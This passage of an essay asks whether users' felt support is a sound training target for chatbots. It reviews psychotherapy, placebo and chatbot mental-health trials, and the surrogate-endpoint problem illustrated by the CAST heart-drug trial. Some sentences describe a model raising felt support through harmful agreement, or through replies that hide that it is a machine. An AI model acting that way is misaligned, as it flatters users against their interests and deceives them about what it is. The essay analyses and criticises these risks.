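If psychotherapy works mostly because the therapist is warm, a kind person without training should do about as well as a professional. Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley tested this at Vanderbilt University in an experiment published in 1979. Experienced psychotherapists treated 15 college students, most of them anxious or depressed. Another 15 similar students saw college professors picked for their ability to form understanding relationships. Treatment lasted up to 25 sessions.

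The professors' students improved as much, on average, as the therapists' students, and both groups did slightly better than the control groups. Supporters of common factors have cited the result ever since, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. With 15 students treated by therapists and 15 by professors, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, several times larger than those researchers argue over today. The students were also young and had moderate problems, and many people like that would respond to any sensible adult who took an interest in them.

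Strupp came to think the averages were misleading. When he went back to individual cases, he found that the trained therapists did especially well with motivated students who formed a good relationship early, while neither therapists nor professors helped hostile or resistant students much. The experiment also had no group that saw an unkind professor, so it is better evidence about whether training is necessary than about whether warmth is enough.

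### Placebos that patients know are placebos

The researchers in Kaptchuk's acupuncture trial told patients that it compared real with placebo acupuncture. They didn't mention the two kinds of practitioner, and explained the trial's real purpose by letter afterwards. If hope helps patients only when someone misleads them, an honest helper can't make much use of it.

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, openly gave placebo pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome. HCPLive's *IBS treatment as effective as nothing in relieving symptoms* reports that the bottle had "placebo" printed on it and that Kaptchuk told patients they didn't need to believe in the placebo effect. The trial had 80 patients, and the comparison group got no pills but had the same amount of contact with the staff. The trial therefore held the relationship roughly constant and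 varied the ritual of taking a pill. After three weeks, 59% of the patients on open placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

The patients weren't deceived, but they still had reason to expect improvement. The researchers had advertised for volunteers for a study of mind and body, and had told patients, truthfully, that placebos had helped people with this condition in earlier trials. Patients also knew which group they were in, and those who got no pills may have rated their symptoms as worse because they were disappointed. In a larger trial from 2021, Anthony Lembo and colleagues added a group who took placebos without knowing whether the pills were real. On the 500-point severity scale, the open placebo group improved by about 91 points, the concealed placebo group by 100 and the group without pills by 52. The 9-point difference between the two placebo groups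 could easily be due to chance.

So expecting to improve seems to help patients even when nobody deceives them, at least with bowel symptoms over a few weeks. But they also seem to need a believable reason to expect improvement, and Kaptchuk could offer one from earlier trials. A helper without such evidence would be promising an improvement that might not happen.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

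The trials so far lasted weeks or months. The best-known test of whether a friendly helper has a lasting effect on someone's life began in 1935, when the Boston physician Richard Clarke Cabot set out to show that a devoted adult friend could keep boys out of trouble. His staff chose boys aged 5 to 13 from poor parts of Cambridge and Somerville in Massachusetts. Teachers considered some of them difficult and others average. The staff sorted 650 boys into closely matched pairs and gave one boy in each pair a counsellor. For an average of five and a half years, the counsellor visited about twice a month, took the boy on outings, tutored him, advised his parents and arranged medical care. Nearly half of these boys also went to summer camp. In 1942 the staff had to drop some pairs because of wartime shortages, which left 253 pairs.

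In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced almost all of the men, by then in their forties. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, members of her team recalled men calling the programme one of the best things that had ever happened to them, asking what had become of their counsellors, and saying they would have gone to prison without them.

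McCord found nothing in the records to support this. Equal numbers of treated and untreated men had criminal convictions. Among men with a criminal record, 78% of the treated group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the untreated group. Fewer of the treated men who replied had white-collar or professional jobs (29% against 43%), and more reported alcoholism or stress-related illness. Among the men who had died, those in the treated group died about six years younger on average. McCord was so surprised that she reran the whole analysis. Two earlier follow-ups had also found no effect on crime. In 1956, for example, 107 treated and 95 untreated men had convictions for serious crimes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

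The study doesn't prove that kindness can do harm, though many people have since cited it as proof. McCord's son told Freakonomics Radio that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven main measures. Gottfredson describes more mixed results, in which 9.5% of each group had died and similar shares had received treatment for alcoholism or in a mental hospital. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, and with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance.

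The groups may not have started out equal either. Gottfredson compared the boys on 20 measurements that staff had taken before the programme and found small differences in favour of the untreated boys on 19. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) also shows a difference in their favour, with the father absent for 31% of the treated boys and 23% of the untreated ones. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) adds that McCord's 1978 analysis ignored the matched pairs, for unknown reasons, though her 1981 analysis used them.

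The apparent effect on early deaths did not last. By the end of 2017, nearly nine in ten of the men had died, and the treated men's risk of having died was 1.05 times that of their partners (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). The median age at death was 69 for treated men and 70 for untreated men.

Nobody has found the benefit that the men described, whether or not the programme harmed them. More than five years of regular attention from an adult whom many remembered with affection made no measurable difference to whether they broke the law. Their gratitude is imperfect evidence of felt support, because they expressed it thirty years later and fewer than half of the treated men returned the questionnaire, who may have been the ones fondest of their counsellors. But a grateful man could easily be mistaken about the benefit, because he knows that he had a counsellor and stayed out of prison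 but cannot know that the boy matched with him, who had no counsellor, stayed out too.

McCord suggested several explanations for the worse outcomes, including that the programme had raised hopes that were later disappointed. Later she and the psychologist Thomas Dishion favoured deviancy training as the explanation, in which boys reward one another with laughter and approval for talking about breaking rules. Treated boys who went to summer camp once did no worse than their untreated partners, but those who went more than once were ten times as likely as their partners to have bad outcomes. However, counsellors chose who went to camp, and they may have sent boys who were already getting into trouble.

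Gottfredson saw something similar with adults in an after-school programme. The group leaders who taught the prevention lessons most effectively also responded approvingly when pupils spoke in favour of misbehaviour. Pupils in the groups where observers saw this were afterwards more likely than a control group to think that illegal, violent or risky behaviour was common and acceptable. A leader who laughs along with a boy's story about shoplifting probably makes him feel liked, but also endorses the shoplifting.

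### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing became popular in the 1980s and 1990s as a way to prevent lasting trauma. Soon after an accident or an attack, a counsellor takes the victim through what happened and what she thought and felt, and explains which reactions are normal. To most people it sounds like what a shaken person needs.

Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs randomly assigned 106 people in hospital in Britain after road accidents to a single debriefing session or ordinary care. Their results from three years after the accident, published in 2000, showed that debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more anxiety as car passengers and poorer everyday functioning. Debriefing did the most harm to those who had been most distressed at the start. These patients had mostly recovered if they received ordinary care, but not if they were debriefed.

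A 2002 systematic review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, pooled 15 trials. It found no sign that a single debriefing session reduces distress or prevents post-traumatic stress disorder. In the one trial that reported the disorder at about a year, people who were debriefed had 2.5 times the odds of having it compared with those who were not (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1). The reviewers recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

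The evidence that debriefing causes harm is weaker than the evidence that it has no benefit. Only 61 of Mayou's 106 patients took part at three years. In the burns trial, which found the raised odds, the debriefed patients started with worse burns and more distress. Defenders of debriefing also argue that its inventors designed it for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a longer programme, not for individual injured patients in hospital. That is a reasonable objection to the harm findings, but it isn't evidence that the intended version works.

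People who received debriefing were often pleased with it anyway. In a 2000 study of Dutch police officers, Ingrid Carlier and colleagues compared officers who had been through a series of debriefings with officers who hadn't. The debriefed officers were highly satisfied, yet six months after the event they were no better off than the others. Most people get over a trauma without treatment, so most people who have a debriefing will feel better later and may well credit the debriefing.

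### Better care at Fort Bragg

Between 1990 and 1995 the US Army spent about $80 million on mental health care for the children of soldiers around Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Families could get help quickly, had a case manager to coordinate it, and had options between a weekly appointment and a hospital stay, such as day treatment and help at home. Leonard Bickman and colleagues followed 984 children there and around two other army posts, where families had only conventional outpatient and hospital care.

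More children got treatment at Fort Bragg than at the other posts, they stayed in it longer, and their families were more satisfied with it. But Bickman reported in 1996 that the children's symptoms and functioning improved no more than at the other posts, and that the care cost considerably more.

Supporters of the programme objected that families had not been randomly assigned, that the other posts also offered decent care, and that a system of services can't help much if its treatments are weak. Bickman addressed the lack of random assignment with a second study, in Stark County, Ohio, which randomly assigned families to a similar system or to finding their own care. Again the system delivered more services without better outcomes. The objection about weak treatments is harder to dismiss, and Bickman largely agreed with it. Prompt, considerate and well-organized care made families more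 satisfied, but their children still needed effective treatment.

Satisfaction with a service is broader than felt support, since it also depends on waiting times and paperwork. The result is relevant mainly because health services, like chatbot developers, often use satisfaction as a sign of quality.

### Friends who talk problems over

The psychologist Amanda Rose has studied a form of support between friends that she named co-rumination. Two friends go over the same problem again and again, speculate about its causes, dwell on how bad it feels and encourage each other to keep talking. In 2002 Rose reported on 608 American schoolchildren, aged about 8 to 15, who had filled in questionnaires about their friendships and moods. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, especially in adolescence.

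Measurements taken at one time can't show whether co-rumination or distress came first, since unhappy children have more problems to discuss. Rose, Carlson and Waller therefore followed 813 pupils for six months in a study published in 2007. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start had closer friendships at the end, but also more depression and anxiety, even when the analysis controlled for how they had felt at the start. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but not more distress. Distressed children also went on to co-ruminate more. The effects were small, and the researchers didn't assign friends to talk in a particular way, so something else about these girls may explain part of the pattern.

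Even so, a late-night conversation with a chatbot is more like co-rumination than like sham acupuncture. The woman from the birthday lunch could spend an hour going over what her sister said and guessing what she meant. She would probably feel understood the whole time and go to bed more upset than when she started.

### Which outcomes follow felt support

Supportive treatment has its clearest effects on pain, distress and morale, at least over a few weeks. These depend partly on how a person judges her own state, and someone who feels less alone and more hopeful may judge it differently. In the acupuncture trial, patients who met a warm practitioner reported less pain and a better quality of life, which are real gains for someone with a chronic illness. Support could also help someone through a bad night or a bereavement, when the aim is to bear the distress and there is no problem to fix.

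Behaviour and later functioning are less closely tied to felt support. A boy's chances of ending up in court depend on his neighbourhood, friends and job prospects, and a counsellor's twice-monthly visits changed little of that. Different outcomes can even move in opposite directions, as Gottfredson found in a school programme in Charleston, South Carolina, that randomly chose which at-risk pupils received counselling and tutoring. Among final-year pupils, 76% of those who received the help graduated, compared with 42% of those who did not, but across the programme the helped pupils reported more involvement with drugs. At every school, most teachers believed the programme had improved discipline. The gain came in schoolwork, where pupils had received tutoring as well as sympathy.

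The division isn't absolute, since alliance also predicts outcomes such as days of sobriety. But alliance includes agreement on tasks, so support may change behaviour mainly by getting people to do other things that work. Support alone would then be expected to comfort people without changing their behaviour, which is roughly what happened in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study.

Feeling supported doesn't always reduce distress either, as debriefing and co-rumination show. One possible reason is where the helper directs the person's attention. The warm acupuncturists asked about the illness once, at length, and then turned to a treatment they spoke of with confidence, whereas most of the talk in a debriefing or a co-ruminating friendship goes back over what went wrong. This is a guess, since no trial has compared the two directly, but it would explain why feeling understood eased the acupuncture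 patients' suffering and did nothing for the other group's, or made it worse.

The second condition for a valid target, that raising felt support causes benefit, therefore holds only partly. A supportive manner combined with confidence and a believable treatment can moderately reduce reported symptoms. Nobody has separated the effect of feeling understood from the effects of the other elements, and the longest trial found no effect on crime. A sympathetic conversation might well mean a calmer evening for the woman and her sister, but there is much less reason to expect it to get them speaking again.

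## Whether language models can supply these factors

The helpers in these experiments were all people. The third condition for a valid target is that felt support also predicts and causes benefit when a model supplies it. Models can certainly make people feel understood, but it is much less clear that this feeling causes the improvement in people who get better while using a chatbot.

### Therabot

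Dartmouth researchers built Therabot, a chatbot based on established psychotherapy methods. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it on 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned participants to the app or a waitlist. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, then stayed available without prompts for another four.

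Depressive symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waitlist group, with a *d* of about 0.85 to 0.90, so the average user improved more than about 80% of people on the waitlist did. Users spent about six hours with the app and sent 260 messages on average. They rated their alliance with Therabot an average of 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers consider comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, said he had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

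Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply such as medical advice. Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies.

The trial is good evidence that offering people Therabot helps them more than making them wait. It can't tell us why, because the two groups differed in so many ways. If the effects simply add up, then

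gap between groups = bond + raised hopes + techniques + daily attention to one's mood + discouragement from waiting

and the trial measured only the total. The high alliance score doesn't help to divide it, since everyone who could form a bond with Therabot also got its techniques. Jacobson compared the results to gold-standard cognitive therapy, but no one in the trial received that, so the comparison depends on other trials with other patients. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a trial with an active control, meaning a comparison group that also gets some kind of help.

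A trial of the Flourish app has the same weakness. Its chatbot asks students about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait. By the end, the app's users reported more positive feelings (*d* = 0.33) and had gained slightly more in belonging and resilience. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. These students weren't patients, so they had less room to improve on those measures.

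Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may have come from perceived support, or from students giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They suspect that the social gains came partly from the activities, which had students talk to other people. When the researchers asked what using the app had been like, 58% of students mentioned better well-being without prompting, a more positive result than the questionnaires showed. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and a third holds shares in it.

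### Trials with better comparisons

The most direct test of what conversation adds is *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), a study from Limbic, a British company that makes a therapy app. The researchers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. One group got the app, whose chatbot taught CBT exercises in conversation and also offered open-ended, sympathetic chat. The other got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. Both groups therefore had roughly the same techniques to practise, but only the app's users had a chatbot to talk to.

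Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's. People who chose the app's guided therapy sessions did see larger falls in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show whether the app and the workbook both worked or whether most people would have improved anyway. The result is still evidence against the idea that a responsive listener adds much to the same exercises, and it comes from a company that had good reason to hope for the opposite.

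Kuta (2026) did roughly the reverse and varied the technique in a pilot study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. In it, 44 people used a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, which focuses on small practical steps. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the group that used neither (*d* = 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Effects on anxiety and well-being were too small to distinguish from chance.

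The near tie between the two chatbots offers only weak support for the common factors view, because a pilot of this size would probably miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. ChatGPT also gives practical suggestions even when users don't ask for therapy, so its users may have received some therapeutic technique too.

*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish trial, gave adults with social anxiety a chatbot that delivered either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the hidden feelings behind a person's fears. Both versions ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users didn't know which therapy they had. Again, symptoms fell by similar amounts in the two groups, and users of both formed an alliance early and kept it. Right after the four weeks, though, neither group was clearly better off than the waiting list, which had itself improved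 by 0.54 standard deviations. A month later, the psychodynamic group was clearly ahead of the waiting list (*d* = 0.65), while the CBT group's lead (0.51) could still have been due to chance. With 102 people in three groups, the trial is weak evidence that the two therapies work equally well.

In one large trial, a chatbot did better than group therapy led by human therapists. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of chatbot use, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the chatbot group ended up about 2.2 points better off than either of the other groups, and it also reported better well-being than both.

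This result is less impressive than it sounds, because group therapy did no better than a waiting list at reducing anxiety. A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the anxiety scores from a nearly identical trial with 977 students, and the two papers may well share most of their participants. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among the chatbot's users but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 both in group therapy and on the waiting list, so more than half of the chatbot's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Protecting students from rising anxiety during a bad term would be a real benefit, but the trial doesn't show that the chatbot can match a therapy that relieves anxiety.

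The advantage over both groups remained three months later, although more than a third of the students had dropped out by then. This is encouraging because a 2024 review, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety at three months.

Waiting lists are an inconsistent basis for comparison. People on the Swedish waiting list improved by half a standard deviation in a month, while the Israeli students on theirs got worse, so the same chatbot could look useless in the first trial and excellent in the second. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, criticize earlier reviews for often pooling trials with different comparison groups.

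### Whether alliance with a chatbot predicts improvement

Alliance scores for chatbots are often respectable. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, users of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot, reported a stronger alliance than people who got an e-book. The review calls Therabot's average alliance score of about 3.6 moderate. But few researchers have checked whether people who form a stronger alliance with a chatbot improve more.

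Shoshani and colleagues found that students who perceived a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more (a standardized coefficient of 0.31) and improved more (0.58). The second figure is about twice the usual correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in human therapy, though the two statistics aren't directly comparable. Because the study randomized who got the chatbot but not how strongly they bonded with it, it also has the familiar problem that students who were already feeling better may have warmed to the chatbot for that reason.

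*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports another Swedish trial that followed alliance and symptoms over time. The trial gave people a nine-week online course in which they practised facing social situations they feared. Most also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week, from either a language model or a human therapist. A psychologist checked every message from the model before it went out and made no changes.

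Among the 86 people with complete data, those with a stronger alliance had slightly fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment (a standardized coefficient of −0.07), while symptoms did not predict later alliance. Flückiger and colleagues found a similar coefficient (−0.065) from session to session in human therapy. However, they compared patients with themselves, whereas the Swedish analysis compared different patients, so a trusting nature or good friends could explain the link. About half of these people had human feedback, so this was not purely a test of alliance with a machine. The researchers add that the result would not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran.

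The same trial suggests that the feedback added little. People who took the course had far less social anxiety at the end than people who waited (*d* = 1.23), but those who also received feedback did no better than those who took the course alone. Only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered the final questionnaire, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people with certain fears need to face them, which the course had them do whether or not anyone wrote to them.

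*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), a study of the German chatbot Clare, still describes the evidence on alliance and longer-term outcomes as limited. So far, bonding with a chatbot seems to correlate with improvement, much as bonding with a therapist does. Nobody has yet varied the bond while keeping the rest of a chatbot's treatment the same and then measured symptoms weeks later.

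### Replies that make people feel heard

Models do very well when people compare single written replies. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, asked 604 members of the public and 216 mental health professionals to write supportive replies to someone who had received an abusive comment online. The comments ranged from a mild insult to a wish that the person would die. Four language models with no special training in emotional support answered the same comments.

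The researchers then asked 431 other people to imagine receiving one of these comments from a stranger and asking for help. Each person read three replies, one from each kind of writer, and rated them from 1 to 7. The model in this part was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Average rating (1–7) | GPT-4o | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes my perspective | 4.95 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Validates my feelings | 5.25 | 4.38 | 4.07 |
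| Helps me act | 5.22 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| I feel heard | 5.43 | 4.39 | 4.15 |
| I feel able to cope | 5.45 | 3.96 | 3.83 |

GPT-4o scored much higher than the professionals on feeling heard (*d* = 0.82) and on feeling able to cope (*d* = 1.15). The results were similar among the 239 people who had suffered online abuse themselves, and the length of the replies did not explain the differences. The models also made more suggestions per reply than the human writers (5.6 against 1.3), and more of their suggestions involved confronting the problem, for example by reporting the abuser or asking friends for support.

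Everyone rated the replies right after reading them, and the insult was one they had only imagined. The coping score is also a weak measure of outcomes, because one of its items is about whether the reply helps the reader make a plan and follow it, and nobody had yet had the chance to follow one. The professionals had only one line of abuse to respond to and couldn't ask questions, although asking questions is much of what a therapist does in a first meeting. Readers even rated the professionals below the public on validating feelings. It seems more likely that a rating of one short message misses most of what clinical training is for than that the training makes people worse at support.

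*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in advice on everyday problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, answered 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared these answers with two of the forum's most popular comments on each post, without knowing who had written what. They ranked the models' answers higher, including on warmth, and the gap widened when they judged which advice would help most in the long run. But they were predicting long-term benefit for strangers, and no one checked those predictions with the people who had written the posts. GPT-4o outscored the newer GPT-5 on every quality except avoiding sycophancy.

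In therapy research, impressions of empathy predicted outcome, which gives some reason to take such ratings seriously. But those impressions came from whole sessions or courses of treatment. A single written reply is more like a single empathic remark, and Elliott and colleagues found that such remarks barely predict outcome.

### When people know that a machine wrote the reply

The people who read the replies to online abuse were not told who wrote them. ChatGPT users know that an AI is replying, and this changes how a reply feels. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues, people described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. They felt more heard by replies the AI had written, but less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI.

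Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of labels in nine studies with more than 6,000 people. A model wrote the replies, but readers who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, not those that only showed understanding. A plausible explanation is that readers can check whether a reply shows understanding of their situation, but can't check whether the writer's sympathy is real.

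It isn't settled whether labeling a reply as AI-written lowers people's ratings of it or labeling a reply as human-written raises them. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which telling people the source of each reply raised their ratings of human replies and left their ratings of ChatGPT's replies about the same.

Their own trial is the best evidence on whether labels affect symptoms, because they gave about half of the people who received feedback a false account of who wrote it. Neither the true author nor the stated one made a detectable difference to social anxiety or to alliance. On a 68-point scale, people who thought they had AI feedback ended up 0.7 points better off than the rest, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse. The trial stopped early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. Many participants also seem to have doubted what they were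 told. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those told that a human wrote their feedback rated it 47 on average, while the others rated it 27. The label also applied only to the feedback, which may itself have had little effect.

If labeling a reply as AI-written lowers felt support but doesn't affect symptoms, then felt support can change without symptoms changing, even when the reply is the same. Honest disclosure also puts a model at a disadvantage when replies are compared on felt support. A developer who trained on felt support alone would reward whatever helps users forget they are talking to a machine.

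### Raising hope honestly

Expectations also affect how people experience a chatbot. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to an AI companion for mental health. The researchers told some people beforehand that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Everyone used the same system, but those who had been told it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathic and effective. These impressions came from a brief conversation and don't show whether anyone's health changed.

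Expectations can also change symptoms. Hlynsson and colleagues describe a study of social anxiety in which all the patients took escitalopram. Some thought it was a placebo chosen for its side effects, and they responded less than a third as often as patients who knew what they were taking. The Swedish participants expected less of AI. Before the trial, 74% found the treatment more credible when they imagined feedback from a human, and 14% when they imagined it from an AI. Yet those who received the model's feedback did not do detectably worse.

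A model that began by describing itself as caring would probably get better ratings, but nobody can currently verify that claim. Kaptchuk's openly labelled placebos suggest a more honest approach, which is to give people a true reason to expect improvement.

A model can do something similar if it talks about the treatment instead of itself. It can tell someone who is afraid of lifts that gradually facing the fear works for most people, and roughly how the process goes. This is true whoever says it, and it gives the person a reason to start. The evidence supports a more modest claim about chatbots themselves. People who used certain therapy chatbots felt better after a few weeks than people on a waiting list, and in one trial a workbook did just as well.

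Honest hope is harder to offer for the troubles that people most often bring to ordinary assistants. Trial results can't show how likely the woman from the birthday lunch is to make up with her sister, and a model that has only her side of the story can't judge whether her case is hopeful. It could truthfully tell her that many family quarrels pass, but that offers little hope. A confident promise would comfort her more, and she might rate it higher, but McCord thought that disappointed hopes were one way the Cambridge-Somerville programme could have done harm.

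### Skill in therapy

Chatbots receive different scores for sympathy and technique when researchers grade them as therapists. *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?* (Perryman, 2026) describes a study in which 65 students with mild or moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot set up to deliver CBT. The researchers scored the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of therapists' competence. It covers general skills, such as empathy and collaboration, and specific ones, such as helping a client find and question an unhelpful belief.

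The chatbot reached the threshold for adequate competence in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its average score was slightly below that of human therapists in 18 earlier studies, though not clearly below the average in the best of those studies. It did well on empathy and collaboration but was less reliable on specific techniques. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) likewise reports that the chatbot struggled to adapt its techniques to the person it was talking to.

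Evidence from human therapy suggests that uneven technique might not matter much, since therapists' rated competence has little to do with outcome. Poor tailoring is more worrying because it also affects the common factors. A patient and therapist can't really agree on tasks that don't suit the patient's problem, and Elliott and colleagues think that empathy helps only when the therapist adjusts to signs that a remark was misjudged. A chatbot could therefore score well for warmth without the tailoring that helps make warmth useful.

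Newer models may well tailor their techniques better. The study used a model small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and most of the chatbots in these trials ran on models that are now a year or two old. But newer models will still have only the client's typed words to work from.

### Whether an alliance needs someone on the other side

Researchers disagree about what high alliance scores for a chatbot mean. Jacobson took the way people used Therabot as a sign that they were forming relationships with it. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube viewers' opinions of AI support, notes the opposing view that users project the qualities of a relationship onto a system that cannot reciprocate.

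There are several reasons to count only the patient's experience. Researchers have always measured alliance mainly by asking patients, and they never required proof that the therapist cared. Agreement on goals and tasks doesn't obviously require feelings on either side. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a rule-based support app for cancer patients. The app almost certainly couldn't care about anyone, but users who agreed more with its goals and tasks were less distressed later. The lack of a human listener can even help, because some people disclose more to a machine when they know it can't judge them, as *Anna vs. Judith* points out.

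The bond is harder to account for in this way. A user who agrees with the questionnaire item that a chatbot is genuinely concerned for her welfare may be mistaken, or she may mean only that its replies sound concerned. In either case, her score doesn't mean quite the same thing as an equal score for a human therapist, so equal averages don't show that the two relationships are alike.

Some of what a therapist offers depends on being able to care, and a model can't easily imitate it. In Wampold's account, a patient who admits to an affair learns something when the therapist still respects her, because the therapist could have recoiled. She learns much less from being accepted by a system that accepts almost everyone. Patients may also do their homework partly because they don't want to let down a therapist who has set aside an hour to ask about it. Hlynsson and colleagues cite evidence that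 people stick with online programmes slightly better, and improve slightly more, when a human guides them.

Defenders of machine alliance can reply that therapists are professionals who are paid for their time, are trained not to recoil, and see their next patient ten minutes later. So therapists and language models differ partly in degree. But a patient can still sense when a therapist is bored or shocked, and that possibility gives the therapist's respect some of its value.

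Which view is right probably depends on the benefit. The experience of support may be enough for a calmer evening or a drop of a few points on a depression score, and the trials so far don't rule that out. Learning that other people can hear the worst about you and stay is different, because it is a belief about people. The woman from the birthday lunch could tell a model everything she is ashamed of in the quarrel and get a kind reply each time, but she still wouldn't know how her sister would react.

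## Why a good predictor can be a bad training target

Even if felt support from a chatbot does predict benefit, developers would still need to know what happens to benefit when they train a model to maximize felt support. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that changes sooner, such as cholesterol.

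### Heart drugs and the CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them, since removing a predictor of death seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the trial had already responded well by the surrogate measure.

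NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent irregular heart rhythms, but these rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early and could not say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

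*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves a surrogate (a measure used in place of the outcome), a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. This can happen if the surrogate partly reflects the patient's condition instead of causing it, or if the treatment also does harm by another route. Both could apply to felt support. It partly reflects recovery already under way, and a model may increase it by agreeing with users in ways that harm them later.

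CAST does not show that surrogates are useless, or even that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know a patient's surrogate score, knowing which treatment she had tells us nothing more about her outcome. If S is the surrogate, T the true outcome and Z the treatment, then

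P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The CAST drugs can't have met the main condition, because if the risk of death had depended only on the number of extra heartbeats, suppressing them would have reduced deaths.

For felt support, Z is the version of the model, S is how supported the user felt and T is how her life goes afterwards. Suppose one version tends to agree and another tends to ask questions. The woman who left the birthday lunch early talks to one of them and rates how supported she felt as 4 out of 5. Prentice's criterion requires that, given this rating, her prospects a month later be the same whichever version she talked to. That is hard to believe if one version told her that her sister was the problem and the other helped her work out what to say to her sister.

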